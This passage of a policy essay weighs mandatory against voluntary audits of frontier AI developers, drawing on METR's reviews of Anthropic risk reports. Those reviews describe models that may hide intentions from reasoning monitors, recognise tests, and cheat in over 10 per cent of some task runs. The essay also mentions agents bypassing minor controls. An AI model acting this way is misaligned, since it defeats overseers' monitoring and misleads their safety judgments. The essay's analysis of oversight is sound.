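In recent guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology and his colleagues conclude that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment just to satisfy a law. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may then find it harder to get the "buy-in" they need for deeper changes.

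Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan also worries about empty assessments, in which a company tests its models to reassure the public without really trying to find problems. But she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them.

The British audit fees support O'Shaughnessy. In 2003, companies about to drop their audits paid £4,270 on average, while those that would keep them paid £5,680. The difference remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for company size and the choice of audit firm. Lennox concludes that the reluctant companies were limiting what they spent on audits they didn't want. A company that resents paying for an audit has little reason to choose a demanding auditor, though a cheaper audit isn't necessarily worse.

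Evidence from Gujarat supports Bauer-Kahan's view. The legal duty to have an audit stayed the same, but new rules on who chose, paid and re-checked the auditors cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Minimal compliance is a problem mainly when the legal minimum is low. A developer can meet a requirement that auditors "consider" biological risks by paying for two days of interviews. If the law instead requires a month of tests on the unreleased model, with the right to fine-tune it, even a reluctant developer must undergo a serious examination.

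Bauer-Kahan's answer doesn't address O'Shaughnessy's point about buy-in. Legislators can only require tests that they or a regulator have thought of, and an auditor who needs to go beyond those tests depends on willing help from company staff. METR's work with Anthropic is the best public record of what that help can produce.

### What METR found by invitation

Since October 2025, METR has published at least five reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviews varied a lot in depth.

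| Published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one formal staff interview | Review for confidential information; no changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one passage reworded |
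| May 2026 | Automated research, up to Opus 4.6 | Report and non-public supporting material | Veto and redaction; no redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction; no redactions |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, models as of July 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

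The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), led to the clearest correction. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, some of which concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a company penalises a model in training for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, and anyone monitoring its reasoning will miss the cheating.

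Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning, but it seems to have been mistaken. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR still thought that Opus 4 might be able to hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing, and might recognise when Anthropic was testing it. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models, and had completed only one of its planned formal interviews by the time it published.

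Five months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again raised models' ability to recognise tests as a major concern. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in invented scenarios where a model with harmful goals might misbehave. METR expected the model to be able to tell that these scenarios were artificial, so good behaviour in them proved little. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one of METR's own sets of long software tasks.

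METR's second major objection concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. But three had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five backed away from those answers after Anthropic contacted them.

METR looked at the same survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly gave a new answer to the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

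METR also objected to the logic of Anthropic's argument that its model couldn't fully automate AI research. Even if people still chose the direction, AI that did all the coding, experiments and analysis could speed up progress enormously, with many of the same dangers.

The October 2026 review was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced its new terms for evaluators.

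Two weeks later, METR published a far deeper study. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR drew on interviews with employees and on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

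### What changed afterwards

Anthropic changed its written arguments considerably. Drafts of the first review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three and nine, some of them new. In March, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report. One of the significant issues was Anthropic's focus on reinforcement learning as the source of harmful goals, although a model could also pick them up at other stages of training. METR also wrote a second version of its May review without the complaint about the miscounted answer, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

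There is less evidence that Anthropic changed how it builds and monitors its models. After METR suggested avoiding unnecessary pressure on a model's reasoning, Anthropic proposed steps toward this for future models, and METR called the steps promising. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool, up from 10 per cent. That would take more resources than rewording a paragraph, and Anthropic had no duty to do it.

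The reviews also came too late to affect some releases. In both March and May, METR was reassured partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. An evaluator who must decide before release can't use that evidence. METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

In at least four of the five reviews, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. That may be right, but METR depended on Anthropic for access and no second team has repeated the work, so outsiders can't rule out that METR was a little too generous.

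The heavy redactions to METR's November assessment would make such a check harder. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His concern is reasonable, but an official with a right to see the full evidence could have checked METR's reasoning without publishing those causes.

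A compliance audit of the kind Illinois will require might have missed most of what METR found. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its safety framework could confirm that the employee survey took place without assessing whether its questions were good. But METR can only do this work at companies that give it access, and few developers have been as open as Anthropic.

### A compulsory minimum with voluntary reviews on top

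A law could require every developer to meet a minimum audit standard, and developers could still invite evaluators to do deeper reviews. An example with invented numbers shows why this combination might work better than mandatory or voluntary audits alone.

Suppose eight developers each have one serious problem. Under a voluntary scheme, four of them invite evaluators to do deep reviews, each with a 60 per cent chance of finding and reporting the problem. The evaluators will find 2.4 problems on average. If a mandate replaces these reviews with basic audits of all eight developers, each with a 25 per cent chance of finding the problem, coverage doubles but the average number of problems found falls to two.

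The result changes if the developers that refuse evaluators are also more careless. The last column of the table assumes that each of those four has two serious problems, which makes 12 in all.

| Arrangement | Problems found out of 8 | Problems found out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reviews of the four volunteers | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Basic audits of all eight | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Basic audits of all eight, plus deep reviews of the four volunteers | 3.4 | 4.4 |

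The combined scheme finds the most in both cases. It also keeps some of the information lost under the British mandate, because customers could still see which companies had gone beyond the minimum. But it needs the most evaluators, and if all four volunteers stopped inviting them because they thought the legal minimum was enough, it would find no more than the basic audits alone.

García Osma and Orozco (2023), in *Voluntary Audit in Small Private Banks*, found that high scrutiny by supervisors was an important reason for banks to choose an audit. This suggests that official attention can encourage voluntary audits as well as replace them. The audited banks were also more cautious about bad loans and less likely to have to restate their accounts later, though careful banks may simply have been more willing to be audited.

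The audited banks were also more likely to manage their results through "real" means, which usually refers to business decisions such as when to sell an asset. Companies may respond to closer checking in one area by making adjustments where auditors can't easily object. An AI developer might similarly keep its safety documents in order but make its riskiest decisions in unrecorded conversations.

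*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways to handle each part of a review, including what information the reviewer uses and what the public learns. A law could require the minimalist version and make the others optional. It could also be stricter on some parts than others, for example by requiring a detailed public summary but letting the reviewer choose the methods.

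Fathom would instead divide verification by type of harm, making it compulsory only for catastrophic risks. It admits that its competitive market of verifiers suits voluntary verification better. This division follows the economics fairly well, since a business can judge the risk to its own files but not the risk to strangers. Its weakness is that verification would remain voluntary for other harms to people who aren't the paying customer, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm. These victims have no more bargaining power than the victims of a catastrophe.

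### Audits triggered by a risk or an incident

A mandate could also apply only when a model becomes dangerous enough or something goes wrong. This would save scarce evaluators for the cases that matter most, but someone would have to decide when a case qualifies.

Developers shouldn't decide alone whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for an audit. Even with months of access, METR was unsure whether Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Companies can also change their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models might give relevant threat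 actors significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold, so an audit might have been due under the old wording.

When people inside a company decide whether to require an outside review, they may also never require one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports but hasn't asked for one. The trustees may have thought it unnecessary while METR was already reviewing parts of the reports. A regulator could base the requirement on facts that are harder to reinterpret, such as a model's score on a fixed test or the computing power used to train it, though these are cruder measures of danger.

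Incidents are easier to recognise. After the Hugging Face attack, a law could have required OpenAI to preserve its records and hand them over at the start, instead of leaving METR and Redwood to notice what was missing. But a company that faces a compulsory investigation after every incident has a reason to call fewer things incidents, so reports from victims and employees would also have to trigger investigations.

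This kind of audit begins only after something has gone wrong, so it would suit problems with early warning signs, such as agents that repeatedly bypass minor controls. It would be a poor substitute for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons before release.

### When a mandate would help

Mandates probably widen coverage. A third of the British companies stopped having audits as soon as they could, and nearly every large platform in Europe published one when the law required it. New York City's hiring law shows that the effect can be small if nobody knows which companies must have an audit. An AI mandate would need an official list of covered developers and a penalty large enough to matter to the largest ones. It would also need enough evaluators, or the audits would be mainly nominal.

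Much of the gain would come from developers that have so far kept evaluators out. Anthropic and OpenAI already invite several evaluators, so a mandate there would mainly keep reviews regular and extend them to neglected risks. It would also stop either company from ending the reviews when relations with an evaluator worsen or a rival is about to release a better model.

The evidence that mandates improve quality is much weaker than the evidence that they improve coverage. A law that only requires companies to hire an auditor could make audits worse on average by bringing in companies that want the cheapest one. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that audits improve when companies can't choose their auditor and someone re-checks the work, and that companies behave better when the authorities act on bad results. In AI, the law would also have to let auditors question a company's methods and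 thresholds, because METR found most of the problems there. Regulators should leave time in each audit for questions that no rule anticipated, like the one that led Anthropic to re-examine how it had trained Opus 4.
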